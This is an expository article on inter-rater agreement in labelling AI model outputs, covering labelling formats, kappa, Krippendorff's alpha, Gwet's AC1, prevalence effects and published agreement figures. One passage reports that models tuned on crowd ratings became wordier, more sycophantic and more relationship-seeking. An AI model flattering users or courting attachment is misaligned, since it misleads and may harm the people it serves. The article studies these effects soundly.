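# Inter-rater agreement and rubric reliability in labelling subjective qualities of AI model outputs

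## What rater agreement measures, and what it leaves out

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who label the same items independently give them the same labels. Psychologists, linguists and media researchers have measured it since the 1950s. AI developers now use it too, because much of what they want from a language model is a matter of judgement. They hire raters to read a model's answers and label them for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and suitable warmth. Two raters often label the same answer differently, and anyone who uses the labels has to decide what that disagreement means.

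### Three ways to label an answer

Suppose someone types "I've had a headache for two days, what should I do?" into a chatbot. One model replies in forty words, advising them to rest, drink water, take a painkiller as the packet directs, and see a doctor if the pain lasts the week. Another model writes two hundred words. It offers sympathy, goes through eight possible causes, describes the warning signs that call for a hospital (a stiff neck, confusion, or sudden, severe pain), and recommends seeing a doctor.

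*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the three usual formats for labelling such answers: a numeric rating of one answer, a choice between two answers, and a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria.

For a rating, the rater reads one answer by itself and gives it a number, say from 1 for useless to 5 for excellent. A rater might give both headache answers a 4. That number partly reflects how good each answer is, but it also depends on the rater's own idea of what a 4 means. A stricter rater with the same opinion of the answers would give them a 3.

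For a preference label, the rater sees two answers together and picks the better one. Raters don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, and a rater who would give both answers a 4 may still readily prefer one. Some studies also ask how strong the preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offered five choices, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". A preference alone doesn't show whether the chosen answer was any good. *ResearchQA* (2025), in which experts compared answers to scholarly questions, addressed this by letting them choose "both bad".

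The remaining format splits the judgement into separate criteria. A rubric is a written set of criteria and scale definitions, and one criterion for the headache prompt might be "names at least one symptom that calls for urgent care". Only the long answer meets it. Real rubrics have many criteria, often with points attached. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics for legal work that award points for substance, structure and style and deduct them for invented or irrelevant material.

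The same rater has now scored the answers equal, preferred the short one, and passed only the long one on the criterion. These judgments are consistent because the rater was judging something different in each format. An agreement figure from one format therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

A checker could look up the boiling point of ethanol, but not whether the headache answers are helpful. The person asking may want to know what to take tonight or whether to worry, and the two answers don't serve those needs equally well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Harmlessness is also hard to judge. Leaving out the warning signs risks a missed emergency, while dwelling on them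 may frighten someone who only needs sleep, and there is no standard way to weigh one harm against the other. Readers also differ on tone, since some find an opening line of sympathy kind and others consider it padding.

Yang and colleagues consider whether an outside event could settle how good a legal brief is. The most obvious one, whether the side that filed the brief won, is a poor measure because good briefs lose on bad facts and weak ones win when the law is plainly on their side. Yang and colleagues conclude that no standard of quality exists independently of the method for judging it, because a rubric or a preference already defines quality.

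*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the textbook reasoning for checking the labelling process instead of the labels. The raters create the labels, so there is no reference set to compare them with. But we can still test whether the process gives the same result when repeated. A different rater should repeat it, since the first might remember their earlier labels. If people who have never spoken to each other choose the same labels, the labels must depend on something they share, which with luck is the answer in front of them and the instructions they were following.

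Artstein also lists the conditions this inference needs. Raters must work from written guidelines, or they can't pass their knowledge on to anyone else. They must work independently, because discussing a case would itself produce agreement. They should come from a population the researchers can describe, so that it is clear what assumptions they brought, and the sample of items should resemble the material as a whole. Researchers must also correct for chance, using coefficients such as kappa and alpha, since two people who toss coins to decide whether a criterion is met will agree half the time.

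### Where the labels go

Many of these labels are used to train models. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use rubrics in training. An automated judge, which is a language model that labels other models' outputs, checks each answer against the rubric's criteria, and its verdicts become the reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared training on human-written rubrics with a simpler method in which a judge gave each answer a single score on a rating scale and a linear formula turned the score into a reward.

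A quirk in the labels can carry over into a model trained on them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tuned a language model on PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot answers. Two years later, they had 530 of those people talk to the tuned versions, which the participants preferred to the off-the-shelf model. The tuned versions were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short session, but Kirk and colleagues suspect they do harm over a longer one.

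Developers also use labels in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *JudgmentBench* holds 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences from practising lawyers on thirty legal tasks, and Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at about $48,500. Few people can afford to label everything by hand at that price, so much of the labelling is automated. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, has 2,593 criteria and uses automated grading, which its makers checked against human grades.

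The other main use of human labels is to check an automated judge. With preferences, the usual measure is accuracy, or how often the judge gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. With ratings, it is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests judges in both ways. But a judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, one expert labelled 320 responses to check the judge, and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels. On one of the harder distinctions, the judge reached a kappa of only 0.52 with the first expert, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two experts reached only 0.54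 with each other, which suggests that the judge's low figure had a good deal to do with the distinction itself.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement between raters does not by itself show that their labels are right, which also depends on reliability and validity. Agreement describes one set of labels, and measures how often these raters gave the same items the same label. Reliability is a property of the labelling procedure, and means how consistent the labels would be with other raters or on another day. Validity is how well the labels capture the quality they are meant to capture. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, uses the example of intelligence to explain that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the test has low validity as a measure of it.

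Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings from the mercury thermometer stay within 0.1 of a degree and those from the infrared one within 0.4, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. But if the factory had printed the mercury thermometer's scale two degrees too high, every reading would be wrong by two degrees, and taking more readings would never reveal the fault.

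Raters can agree perfectly without measuring the quality they were asked to label. If two raters always pick the longer of two answers, their raw agreement (the share of cases in which they give the same label) will be 100 per cent, and every chance-corrected coefficient will be perfect as long as the longer answer is not always on the same side. They will also make the same choices next month, but they will have measured only length. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of an event may likewise share a prejudice and both be wrong.

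Raters' tendency to score longer answers higher is well documented. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the PRISM ratings, where a survey had asked people how much they cared about seven attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. The survey didn't ask about length, but of the twelve features that Chen and colleagues computed from the text of the answers, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words.

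This makes the ratings only partly invalid, and it is difficult to say which part. The long headache answer is long partly because it contains the warning signs, and a rater who rewards it for those is rewarding the right thing. Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of quality. They had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and the better documents turned out to be longer as well. So they regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to make it the longer one, and had lawyers judge 300 of these reversed comparisons. Assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as a lack of it hurts, about 66 per cent of the better document's original advantage over chance was associated with length. They do not call all of this bias, since careful legal work may need the extra length. The preference for longer answers is harder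 to defend in medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which looked at answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were again systematically longer, but preference was associated with lower scores on the rubric's safety-critical dimensions.

Raters can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent. If one careful rater thinks a good answer tells you what to do and stops, while another wants reassurance and a full account, they will often disagree across a hundred prompts like the headache one. But if they repeat the exercise a month later, each will make nearly the same choices as before.

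The PRISM ratings show a milder version of this. Chen and colleagues found that raters differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, and that those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But half of the raters held six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate any one person's taste very precisely.

Some raters have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM rater had scored the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model says hello back and offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They chose this extreme case because it was inconsistent. In a more ordinary case, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Low agreement between raters could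 come from firm opinions that differ or from opinions that were never firm, and researchers need repeat labels from the same person to tell which. Even repeat labels don't show whether a rater is judging the intended quality. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while measuring something other than what the researchers intended.

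### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Artstein and Poesio draw the traditional conclusion from disagreement, that either some of the raters are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. That follows if each item has one correct label. But two careful raters with different tastes can disagree without either making a mistake, and it is hard to blame the scheme for recording what they think.

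Whether disagreement between raters is a defect depends on what the researchers asked for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling invites raters to give their own views, as a survey would, with questions such as "Which of these answers about headaches would you rather receive?" Prescriptive labelling asks raters to apply one written standard, whatever they privately think, with questions such as "Our policy is that health answers must name the symptoms that call for urgent care. Does this one?"

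Under descriptive labelling, low agreement is a useful finding. If raters split evenly between the short headache answer and the long one, then people differ about what they want from a chatbot when they have a headache. Röttger and colleagues add that agreement coefficients can at best show how subjective such a task is, and do not measure rater performance or dataset quality. They also acknowledge that, without a correct label to compare against, a real difference of opinion looks the same as an accidental click.

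Under prescriptive labelling, low agreement is a fault, which Röttger and colleagues describe as a "call to action". Either raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. If, for example, one rater counts "see a doctor if the pain lasts the week" as naming an urgent symptom and another does not, someone should rewrite the criterion to settle the point and test it again. Artstein describes this loop of drafting, testing and revising as standard practice before full-scale labelling begins. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues on hate speech, raters with detailed guidelines agreed far more than raters giving a personal view. However, guidelines always have gaps, and raters fill them with their own judgement. Agreement also does not make the policy a good one, though a written policy has the advantage that other people can read it and object.

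A company that must enforce a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find offensive needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argued that dataset creators usually chose neither approach, which left them with labels that neither record a range of opinion nor follow a single standard. RLHF can cause a related confusion. Raters may answer a descriptive question, such as which answer they prefer, but a reward model that learns the majority's choice and gives each answer a single score treats their replies as if they had all applied one standard. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the short headache answer, the reward model learns that the short answer is better and counts the other 40 preferences as errors in its training data.

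## How kappa, alpha and related coefficients are computed, and how they mislead

Agreement coefficients correct raw agreement for the matches that even coin-tossing raters would produce. Most of these coefficients have the form

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first bracket is the agreement raters reached beyond chance, and the second is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Perfect agreement therefore gives 1, agreement at the level expected by chance gives 0, and agreement below that level gives a negative value.

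The difficulty is that nobody can observe chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that its value always depends on a model of how people would have labelled without the agreement of interest. Statisticians have proposed several such models, which can give very different figures for the same labels.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each label two sets of 100 chatbot answers as harmful or harmless. They agree on 80 answers in each set. The first set is balanced between the two labels, while the second is skewed towards harmless.

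| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark harmful | 40 | 5 |
| Both mark harmless | 40 | 75 |
| Only Ana marks harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben marks harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. In the balanced set, Ana and Ben each mark 50 answers harmful. If they had scattered those labels at random, both would have marked the same answer harmful 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time, and both would have marked it harmless another 0.25 of the time. Chance agreement is 0.50, so

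kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

In the skewed set, each marks 15 answers harmful and 85 harmless. Random scattering would give 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for harmful and 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 for harmless, which makes chance agreement 0.745. Now

kappa = (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.055 ÷ 0.255 = 0.22

Kappa has fallen by almost two thirds, although Ana and Ben disagreed on the same number of answers. This is the prevalence effect, which many papers call the kappa paradox. When one label dominates, raters who use it most of the time will often agree by chance, so a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply. In the balanced set, random labelling would produce 50 disagreements in 100, and Ana and Ben had 20. In the skewed set, it would produce about 25, so their 20 disagreements are only slightly better than chance.

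The effect mostly doesn't apply to preference labels. If researchers shuffle which answer appears on the left, raters will choose left and right about equally often, so chance agreement will be close to 0.50 and raw agreement of 75 per cent will always give a kappa of about 0.50. Harm labels and rubric criteria can still be affected, since most answers may be harmless and most criteria met.

### More raters and missing labels

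Cohen's kappa only works for two raters who have both labelled every item. Fleiss's kappa, from 1971, handles more than two. It calculates the share of rater pairs who gave the same label to each item, then averages these shares across items to get raw agreement. It estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled labels, ignoring differences in how often each rater used each label.

Suppose a third rater, Cleo, labels the skewed set. Cleo agrees with Ana and Ben on the 80 answers where they agree. On the other 20, Cleo sides with Ana on ten and Ben on ten, and marks ten of those 20 harmful. All three pairs of raters agree on the 80 unanimous answers, but only one pair in three agrees on each of the disputed ones, so raw agreement is 0.80 + 0.20 × ⅓ = 0.867. The three raters together have marked 15 per cent harmful, so chance agreement is still 0.745, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.122 ÷ 0.255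 = 0.48. Ana and Ben agree no more than before, but kappa went up because it now averages over three pairs, and Cleo agrees with each of the others on 90 answers. With three raters and two labels, at least two raters must match on every answer, so raw agreement can't fall below a third.

Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels on every item, which large labelling projects often can't supply, but Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure for content analysis, where the large choice of coefficients caused confusion. In its general form, alpha is one minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*).

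Both quantities come from a coincidence matrix, a table that counts pairs of labels given to the same item. Each answer in the skewed set is entered twice, once with Ana's label first and once with Ben's. The five answers that both marked harmful give 10 entries, the 75 that both marked harmless give 150, and the 20 they disagreed on give 20 in each of the two disagreement cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
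|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Harmless | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Observed disagreement is 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the pool of 200, without putting the first one back, will differ: (30 × 170 + 170 × 30) ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.256. So

alpha = 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.256 = 0.22

For the balanced set, expected disagreement is 0.5025 and alpha is 0.60. Alpha shows the prevalence effect just as kappa does.

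The matrix still works when some labels are missing. An answer that only Ana labelled has no pairs, so it drops out. An answer with three labels contributes all its pairs at half weight, so that each label still counts once. For a numeric scale, the calculation multiplies each cell by the squared difference between the two ratings before adding the cells up.

Alpha pools the raters' labels, as Fleiss's kappa does, and adds a small correction for sample size. It can therefore differ from Cohen's kappa even for two raters with unordered labels and no missing labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, wrongly describes the two as equivalent in that case. They match here only because Ana and Ben use "harmful" equally often. If Ana alone had made all 20 of the disputed harmful calls, she would have marked 25 answers harmful and Ben 5. Raw agreement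 would still be 80 per cent and alpha would still be 0.22, but Cohen's chance agreement would drop to 0.725. Kappa would then rise to 0.27, even though the raters would differ systematically in how readily they call an answer harmful.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet blamed the prevalence effect on the way kappa estimates chance, and proposed AC1 with a different estimate. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, a medical benchmark in which two physicians checked the grading, used AC1 for this reason and set out the steps. Take each label's average share across the raters, multiply it by one minus itself, add up the results, and divide by the number of labels minus one. In the skewed set, that gives 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and

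AC1 = (0.80 − 0.255) ÷ (1 − 0.255) = 0.545 ÷ 0.745 = 0.73

In the balanced set, AC1's chance agreement is 0.50 and the coefficient is 0.60, the same as kappa. The two differ only when the labels are unbalanced. As one label becomes more common, kappa's chance agreement rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. With two labels, it equals 1 minus the pooled kappa's chance agreement, which is why AC1 subtracts 0.255 where the pooled kappa subtracts 0.745.

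Eighty agreements in a hundred have now produced three figures for the skewed set: 0.22 from kappa, 0.22 from alpha, and 0.73 from AC1.

### Ratings on a scale

All of the calculations so far count every disagreement equally. On a scale from 0 to 4, though, a 3 against a 4 is a much smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, weights each disagreement by its size. It is one minus the ratio of the average observed disagreement weight to the average expected by chance. Linear weights count a gap of two points twice as much as a gap of one. Quadratic weights use the squared gap, so two points count four times as much as one, and four points sixteen times.

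Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same ten answers from 0 to 4. Each of them uses every score twice, and they give the same score to six answers. In one version, they differ by one point on each of the other four. In another, one of them gives 0 and the other gives 4 each time they disagree.

| | Four gaps of one point | Four gaps of four points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
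| Linear weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.90 | −0.60 |

In the first version, the average squared gap is 4 × 1 ÷ 10 = 0.4. It would have been 4 if the raters had assigned their scores at random, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.90. In the second version, the average squared gap is 4 × 16 ÷ 10 = 6.4, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 6.4 ÷ 4 = −0.60.

A paper that reports "kappa" for a rating scale without naming the weights omits a choice that can move the figure from 0.50 to 0.90. Quadratically weighted kappa can also be high when raters seldom give the same score, provided their scores are seldom far apart. That may be enough for ranking models, but not if an answer passes with a 3 and is blocked with a 2.

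Weights don't remove the prevalence effect either. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 4 to eight answers out of ten, and on each of the other two, one gives a 4 and the other a 3. They never differ by more than a point. But random scattering of such uniform scores would produce an average squared gap of only 0.18, against the 0.20 they actually had, and quadratic weighted kappa is −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, ran into this with its quality ratings, where one score accounted for most of the labels. When chance agreement is that close to raw agreement, small changes in either can swing kappa widely, even below zero. The same study had another measure, a count of reasons for citation, whose values were well spread, and there kappa behaved normally, at 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic ones. (A quadratic figure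 below the linear one usually means that the disagreements were few but some of them were large.)

When ratings are skewed, researchers can use AC2, the weighted version of Gwet's coefficient, as Meta did with the labels for its Llama 2 models. AC2 with quadratic weights is about 0.98 for the ten nearly identical ratings above.

The table below sets out which measure suits which job. It mostly follows James.

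| Coefficient | Raters | Missing labels | Ordered scales | Chance estimated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No | Each rater's own use of labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two | No | Yes | Each rater's own use of labels |
| Fleiss's kappa | Several, equal number per item | No | No | Pooled use of labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | Pooled use of labels |
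| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Yes | AC2 only | Pooled use of labels, by another formula |

### Is the prevalence effect a defect of kappa?

Kappa can mislead because it can change when the raters haven't. Suppose each answer has a right label, and that Ana and Ben each get about 11 per cent of answers wrong, independently of each other. If half the answers are truly harmful, we should expect the balanced table, with 40 joint harmful labels and 40 joint harmless ones. If only about 5 in 100 are truly harmful, we should expect the skewed table. Their kappa is 0.60 on the first set and 0.22 on the second, although their error rates are the same. Anyone who used kappa to compare them with a second team, working on a different set of answers, could easily misjudge which team labels more accurately.

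Kappa also estimates chance agreement as if the raters labelled 85 in 100 answers "harmless" without reading them. But Ana and Ben did read the answers, and most were harmless, so it seems unfair to deduct their agreement on clear cases as luck.

Defenders of kappa can point to the harmful labels. In the skewed set, Ana marks 15 answers harmful and Ben agrees on five of them. If Ben had labelled at random, he would have agreed on about two. That is a poor result if the aim was to find harmful answers, and 0.22 describes it fairly. If each rater errs 11 per cent of the time, the labels are also less accurate than in the balanced set. Fewer than a third of the answers Ana marks harmful would be truly harmful, compared with almost nine tenths in the balanced set, because even a small error rate among 95 harmless answers produces more false alarms than there are harmful answers to find.

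AC1 can be high even when raters label at random. Suppose two people each mark 15 answers in 100 as harmful at random, without reading them. They will agree about 74.5 per cent of the time, and kappa will be about 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be (0.745 − 0.255) ÷ 0.745 = 0.66. Menzner and Leidner note more generally that AC1 can be positive when raters label independently of each other from the same skewed distribution. Ana and Ben's AC1 of 0.73 is much less impressive when compared with 0.66.

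So kappa is a reasonable measure of how reliable these labels are on these items, but a bad measure of how careful the raters were. The prevalence effect is a defect only if we wanted to measure the raters' care. Replacing kappa with AC1 doesn't fix this because, as Menzner and Leidner report from the statistical literature, AC1 is based on a different model and so measures something else. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results and to report at least one other beside it. When the values are as far apart as 0.22 and 0.73, it is tempting to choose the coefficient after seeing the results.

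### When nearly every label is the same

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the effect. Its benchmark tests whether an AI assistant correctly applies or sets aside a remembered user preference, depending on the situation. Two raters independently checked 200 pairs of test situations on several points.

| What the raters judged | Judgements | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
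|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the preference applies in the situation | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Whether the preference is still valid | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Whether the request is natural and answerable | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Whether the pair is properly controlled | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Whether a candidate reply is acceptable | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

The lowest raw agreement in the table comes with the second-highest kappa, and 97.75 per cent comes with a kappa just below zero. Lu and colleagues give enough detail to check the calculation. One rater accepted 397 of the 400 requests and the other accepted 394. Chance agreement is therefore (397 × 394 + 3 × 6) ÷ 400² = 0.9777, and

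kappa = (0.9775 − 0.9777) ÷ (1 − 0.9777) = −0.010

One rater found three faulty requests and the other found six, with none in common. If they had agreed on just one, kappa would have been 0.21. AC1 for their actual labels is 0.98. The counts of faults found and shared are much more informative than either coefficient alone. Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement on the dominant label doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions, which seems right. But nine rejections are too few to show that the raters would keep disagreeing about exceptions if they saw more.

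The other rows show extreme cases. On whether the preference was still valid, both raters said yes every time, so chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. On pair control, one rater accepted every pair and the other rejected only one. When only one rater gives the same answer every time, chance agreement equals raw agreement, so kappa is 0 however often the two agree.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for the same reason. Two raters checked samples of an automated system's output, most of which was correct, and in some samples one rater gave every item the dominant label. The paper reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, which is good practice, and cites raw agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. They are evidence that the raters reliably judged most of the output to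 be correct, but not that they reliably identified errors in the samples where one rater reported none.

The low kappas in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) are harder to explain. The paper audits language models against their developers' published behaviour guidelines. Three paid raters judged whether each of 60 model responses complied with a statement from OpenAI's guidelines, and the kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low values to most of the responses being compliant.

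That may be part of the reason, but they report the kappas without the raw agreement or the number of responses each rater marked compliant, and the explanation depends on both. If raters marked 95 per cent of responses compliant, a kappa of zero would mean raw agreement of about 90 per cent, much as in PairPref. In the main experiment, however, GPT-4.1 marked about 76 per cent of its own responses compliant. If the human raters' rate was similar, a kappa of zero would mean raw agreement of only about 64 per cent. Skew also can't produce a kappa near zero unless the raters fail to pick out the same exceptions. With only 60 responses, the uncertainty is large as well. If raters labelled at random, marking 76 per cent of responses compliant, kappa would fall within about 0.25 of zero 95 per cent of the time. All three kappas are inside that range, so they are consistent with either no agreement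 beyond chance or a modest amount.

### Rubrics with many criteria

A rubric adds to this problem because each criterion has its own balance of yes and no. Menzner and Leidner show that when researchers average raw agreement and chance agreement across criteria to compute one coefficient, the result is a weighted average of the criteria's separate coefficients. Pooled kappa gives the most weight to criteria that raters tick half the time, and none to those they always or never tick. Pooled AC1 gives the most weight to criteria with the most uneven split between yes and no.

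Suppose a rubric has two criteria, and Ana and Ben's labels match the balanced set on one and the skewed set on the other. The combined kappa is 0.47 and the combined AC1 is 0.68. If the rubric gains ten criteria that no answer meets, such as "recommends a surgeon by name", and both raters mark them all "no", kappa stays at 0.47. Raw agreement rises from 80 to 97 per cent and AC1 from 0.68 to 0.96, though the raters are no better at judging the original two criteria.

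Menzner and Leidner illustrate the padding with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People disagree about which of the two they see, but they all agree that there is no elephant, and adding more absent animals to the list makes their overall agreement look higher. Menzner and Leidner don't dismiss all shared "no" labels. An aircraft engineer should find few of the defects on a checklist, and confirming that the others are absent is a large part of the job. A shared "no" is meaningful if the raters really considered the criterion and its absence was worth confirming. A safety rubric can easily contain some criteria that meet these conditions and others that don't, so it makes sense to report agreement for each criterion as well as for the whole rubric.

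### Thresholds

Sooner or later someone asks whether 0.60 is good. The usual answer comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, whose bands for kappa are these:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

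They acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary and offered them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. They didn't derive the bands from evidence about what labels of a given quality can support.

Krippendorff sets stricter thresholds for alpha in his textbook on content analysis. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. He also argues that the minimum should be higher when mistakes would have more serious consequences. This is a better principle than a fixed scale of adjectives, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be 0.667.

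Ana and Ben's score of 0.60 on the balanced set counts as "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but Krippendorff's rule would discard the labels. The number of available labels can also move a team between bands. If two raters each choose the right label 85 per cent of the time, with their errors independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, their kappa will be about 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten. James adds that no set of thresholds is universally accepted, and describes a proposal to replace fixed cut-offs for subjective tasks with a benchmark based on replications of the labelling.

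The Landis and Koch bands are least defensible when researchers apply them to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a methods review, warns against this because values of AC1 and kappa aren't comparable. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in video, uses the bands to call agreement across its domains "substantial to near-perfect". Its second rater agreed with the original quality checks 91 per cent of the time, for an AC1 of 0.879. For surgical videos, raw agreement was 83 per cent and AC1 was 0.782. If the checks had only two possible outcomes, those two figures imply a pooled kappa between 0.1 and 0.3, which is slight or fair on the same scale. Most of the original checks had passed, so the labels probably show that the surgical data are mostly acceptable, but they provide much less evidence about whether two people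 would reject the same clips.

### What belongs beside the coefficient

A kappa computed from 100 answers is an estimate, and another 100 answers from the same source would give a different one. A confidence interval shows how much the estimate might plausibly vary. For the balanced set, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.44 to 0.76, which spans two of Landis and Koch's bands. For the skewed set, the interval is about −0.03 to 0.46. This includes zero, so Ana and Ben can't rule out that they agree no better than chance. Skew makes kappa less certain as well as lower, because kappa then depends heavily on the few harmful answers. If Ana and Ben had both labelled two of their disputed answers harmful, kappa would have risen from 0.22 to 0.33 in the skewed set, but only from 0.60 to 0.64 in the balanced set.

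Where no convenient formula exists, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from their items, allowing repeats, recompute the coefficient, and do this thousands of times to see how much it varies. Hughes (2021), *krippendorffsalpha*, provides software that does this for alpha. The resampling has to match how the items were collected. Lu and colleagues built their situations in pairs, so they resampled whole pairs 5,000 times and found an interval of 0.965 to 1.000 for the kappa of 0.985. Treating the 400 related situations as independent could have made the interval too narrow.

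Raw agreement and the label distribution take little space to report and are more useful than a second decimal place in the coefficient. With two raters and two labels, readers can reconstruct the whole table from raw agreement, the number of items and each rater's count of "harmful", and then compute any other coefficient they prefer. Menzner and Leidner also suggest reporting agreement on each label separately. In the skewed set, when one rater marks an answer harmless the other agrees 88 per cent of the time, but when one marks it harmful the other agrees only 33 per cent of the time. A single coefficient would not show that agreement is much lower on the harmful label. Researchers should also state which labels went into the calculation, since discarding disputed items raises kappa even though the raters' labels haven't changed.

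## How much raters agree on helpfulness, harmlessness and tone

In the best-known preference datasets, two people comparing chatbot answers for general helpfulness pick the same one 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they guessed. For harmlessness and tone, published agreement coefficients range from about 0.1 to above 0.9. Much of that range comes from differences in the raters, the scales, the coefficients used and the models rated, so a figure is hard to interpret without those details.

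### Helpfulness

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four texts written by a language model. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with raters hired through the labelling company Scale AI 38 per cent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 per cent on summaries. Guessing among four options produces 25 per cent agreement, so the three figures correspond to kappas of about 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28.

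*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported what appears to be better agreement. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. These raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group, whom OpenAI didn't screen and whose labels it didn't use for training, reached 77.3 per cent. For a choice between two answers, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The lower kappa is almost the same as the 0.47 from the 2019 study, even though raw agreement there was only 60 per cent. The two groups may have labelled answers of different difficulty, so the unscreened group's higher figure doesn't show that screening failed.

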